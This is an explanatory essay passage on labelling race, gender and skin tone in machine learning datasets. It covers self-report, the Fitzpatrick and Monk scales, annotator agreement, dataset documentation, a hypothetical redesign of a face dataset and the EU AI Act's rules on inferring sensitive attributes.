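Curators often skip even the first of these. Among the 135 datasets that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only text datasets, and no image datasets, came with statistics on agreement. For 48.5% of the datasets, the creators relied on how well a model performed after training, which can improve for reasons unrelated to the quality they claimed.

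All this takes time that researchers get little credit for. Only 40 of the 135 papers were mainly about a dataset, and the rest also had to present a new model or method. Zhao and colleagues make a reasonable case for their recommendations, but they don't compare datasets made with and without them. The evidence is better for particular checks, such as Khan and Fu's test, which showed how differently four datasets assign race.

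### Ask people, and ask separate questions

Self-report makes people the authority on their own identity. Andrus and Villeneuve think it probably gives the most accurate labels but also the most gaps, because many people won't answer. Those gaps can hide the problem a curator is looking for.

Suppose an app fails for 20% of one group and 10% of another. In the second group, one in five people answers the survey, whether or not the app failed for them. In the first group, one in five of those the app worked for answers, but only one in ten of those it failed for does, because they trust the company less. The survey will show failure rates of about 11% in the first group and 10% in the second, so almost all of the disparity disappears.

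Privacy technology might persuade more people to answer. Apple has used *differentially private federated statistics* to check a product for bias, according to Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*. Roughly, people's answers stay on their devices, and the company receives only totals with random noise added. This makes leaks less damaging, but it doesn't improve the categories.

Self-reported categories can still mislead. One practitioner described a platform that recorded gender as "male", "female", "custom" or "unknown". "Custom" didn't necessarily mean non-binary, and "unknown" covered both people who had refused to answer and people who had never filled in the field. An analyst who treats either group as a gender is grouping people by how they handled the form rather than by gender.

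A clinic and its patient can interpret a single question about sex or gender differently. Asking about each separately solves this problem. Official bodies disagree about which question should be the default, but a form can include both. However, the two answers together may reveal that someone is transgender, even if neither does alone, so a curator who needs only one answer should ask only that question.

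Race may need more than one column for the same reason. A man might describe himself as Punjabi and tick "Asian" on a form, while airport staff take him for Middle Eastern. Which of these to record depends on the study's question, and a study of inherited disease would need another column for ancestry. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that if a dataset has only self-reported race, an analyst is likely to miss discrimination based on how others see people. The conflicting results that Hanna and colleagues cite are fairly good evidence that the choice of column matters.

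Adding columns also divides the people in a dataset into smaller groups. Andrus and colleagues note that five attributes with four options each produce 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. A dataset of 10,000 people would average about ten people per combination.

### Replacing race with skin tone

Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and because people of one race can have very different skin tones. Using skin type may avoid the argument about race, but the scale they used wasn't designed to measure skin tone.

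The Fitzpatrick scale classifies how easily skin burns and tans. Dermatologists developed it in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for white patients, and later added two types for darker skin. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared the Fitzpatrick types of 345 volunteers with readings from a colorimeter, an instrument that measures the light skin reflects. The volunteers' Fitzpatrick types were more closely related to the race they reported than to the measured lightness of their skin. A researcher who adopted the scale to avoid using race could therefore still be roughly measuring race.

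Photographs are also unreliable evidence of skin tone. Howard and colleagues found that estimates from different pictures of the same person varied a lot, and they used simulations to show how such errors can make race look like a cause when it isn't.

A simple version of their argument goes like this. Suppose a face recognition system's performance depends only on skin lightness. Let ρ be the correlation between lightness and race, and let *r* be the reliability of the lightness measurement (the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people). An analyst who tries to separate the two influences by regression will find

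apparent effect of race = ρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²)

in units where the true effect of lightness is 1 and the true effect of race is 0. With a perfect measurement, *r* is 1 and race correctly appears to have no effect. If ρ is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, race appears to have an effect of 0.59, and measured lightness an effect of only 0.37. Race wins because it serves as a second, less noisy measurement of lightness.

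Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, designed a ten-tone scale that covers darker skin better. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, including Monk, tested it at Google in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023). Trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled photographs of 19 people. Annotators within each country agreed closely, with reliability coefficients of 0.90 to 0.96 for good photographs and 0.82 to 0.95 for badly lit ones. The median label was within one tone of Monk's judgement for 18 of the 19 people.

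Monk's judgement shows what he intended the scale to mean, so this is evidence that people can learn the scale, not that their labels match the measured colour. Annotators' answers also varied by country. In an earlier test with professional photographers, those in India tended to rate one person's skin tone from 3 to 5, and those in the United States from 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues therefore suggest using ten annotators per difficult image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. For the 86,809 faces they labelled in a larger web collection, that would mean about 868,000 judgements instead of 260,000.

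In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, two annotators chose the same tone on the Monk scale only 38.8% of the time, but they came within one tone of each other 88% of the time, compared with about 28% if they had picked at random. The labels are good enough to compare broad groups. The team's ten-page instructions told annotators not to infer skin tone from race.

It's hard to know whether annotators can follow that instruction. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that they agreed more about pictures of faces than about patches of skin. The face may help them allow for the lighting, but it may also let them guess the person's race and choose the tone they expect. Schumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which a person's inferred race affected how dark others thought their skin was.

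Raters agree more when they assess skin tone in person. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, two raters in a clinic reached a kappa of 0.75 on the Monk scale, counting near misses as partial agreement, but only 0.37 and 0.45 on the two parts of a Pantone scale. Repeated colorimeter readings were almost perfectly consistent, at 0.98. A colorimeter is the best choice for testing a camera, but it can't measure skin in a photograph from the web.

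Even a perfect measure of skin tone wouldn't measure race. Someone from Chennai and someone from Lagos can have the same tone on the ten-tone Monk scale, and a dataset with equal numbers of people at each tone might include nobody from East Asia. A developer who calls such a dataset "racially balanced" has replaced one reified category with another.

### Does documentation change practice?

The remedies described so far only help people who know about them, so reformers have also proposed standard documents to accompany each dataset. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and her colleagues proposed the best known of these, the *datasheet*. Ciston describes it as covering a dataset's contents, purpose, collection and recommended uses, so that people can choose the right dataset for their task.

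*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) adapts datasheets for data from social media and other online platforms. It combines them with a method that survey researchers use to trace errors to each stage of a study. Several of its 42 questions bear directly on reification. Dataset creators have to state which construct the dataset measures, which parts of it the data leave out, and whether anyone has tested its validity. They also have to explain how they combined several annotators' answers into one label, and whether they inferred any personal attributes.

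Creators who answer these questions honestly will find it hard to present a guess as a fact. But when Fröhling and colleagues published the form, they had only planned their study of how researchers use it. In a small 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd gave machine learning engineers a flawed dataset and gave some of them a datasheet with it. The datasheet helped them notice ethical problems. This is encouraging, though it is harder to abandon a convenient dataset at work than to notice a problem in an experiment.

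Many creators don't fill in the forms at all. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) examined the documentation of more than 7,000 datasets on Hugging Face. Creators had completed every recommended section for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

More recent evidence suggests that disclosure alone doesn't change much. In Ghosh and Wilson's 2025 review, most of the papers that treated gender as binary listed this as a limitation. If the researchers had no better data, another documentation form wouldn't have helped them. Documentation seems most likely to change practice when someone acts on it, for example when a journal rejects a paper that doesn't explain its labels.

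### Rewriting a face dataset

A hypothetical company wants to know whether its phones recognise their owners' faces equally well for different people in the United States. It has photographs of 10,000 volunteers. Its old specification has a "race" field with seven options and a "gender" field with two, M and F. Three annotators filled in both fields from the photographs, and the company used the majority label.

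A better specification would start from the purpose. The company wants to find people for whom the phone fails, so it needs to know how they look to a camera and which groups they belong to by their own account. It has no use for strangers' opinions about their race, because the phone doesn't respond to those opinions. The new specification therefore leaves perceived race out. (The figures for agreement are invented.)

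| Field | What it records | Who supplies it | Permitted use | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own_gender | Answer to "What is your gender?", with options and a blank space | The volunteer, if willing | Comparing failure rates | 98% gave the same answer a month later |
| gender_presentation_votes | Votes for "masculine", "feminine" or "can't tell" | Ten annotators who see only the photograph | Finding failures linked to appearance | Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 |
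| own_race_ethnicity | Every option ticked on the 2024 federal list, with a blank space | The volunteer, if willing | Comparing failure rates within the United States | 95% gave the same answer a month later |
| monk_tone_votes | Votes for one of ten skin tones | The same ten annotators | Finding failures linked to skin tone, never as a substitute for race | 90% of votes within one tone of the median |

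Someone like Andrea, whom the old file would have listed as male, might now have "non-binary" in the first field and nine votes for "masculine" in the second. The two entries don't conflict, because the first records how the person identifies and the second records how annotators perceived them.

The new version is more expensive. The two fields with votes need 200,000 judgements, compared with 60,000 for the old specification, and the company has to contact its volunteers twice. A curator with photographs from the web couldn't fill in the volunteers' fields, and should leave them out instead of guessing.

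Small groups are also a problem. If 60 of the volunteers are non-binary and the phone fails for 5% of them, it fails for three people. A 3% failure rate would produce about two failures, so the company couldn't tell the two rates apart. It would have to recruit more non-binary people, which it could do only because it had asked about gender.

A later user can still delete three of the fields and rename the fourth "gender". The long field names are a small defence against this, because someone who copies a column into another file copies its name too, but often doesn't include the datasheet.

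### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between labelling a dataset and sorting people. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use biometric data, such as an image of a face, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A shop camera that inferred each customer's race would break this rule. Gender isn't on the list, so the ban doesn't cover inferring it, though other rules may.

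The ban doesn't apply to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission explained in its February 2025 guidelines that developers may need such labels to make sure a dataset represents all groups. The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, provided other data isn't enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them and letting more developers use sensitive data for this purpose.

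The Act takes its definition of sensitive data, which includes "racial or ethnic origin", from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The preamble to that law states that using the term "racial origin" doesn't mean the EU accepts theories that there are separate human races. Lawmakers needed a word for what racists discriminate against, but didn't want to endorse the racists' biology. A company that adds a "racial origin" column to its database has the same need, but the column doesn't include that disclaimer.
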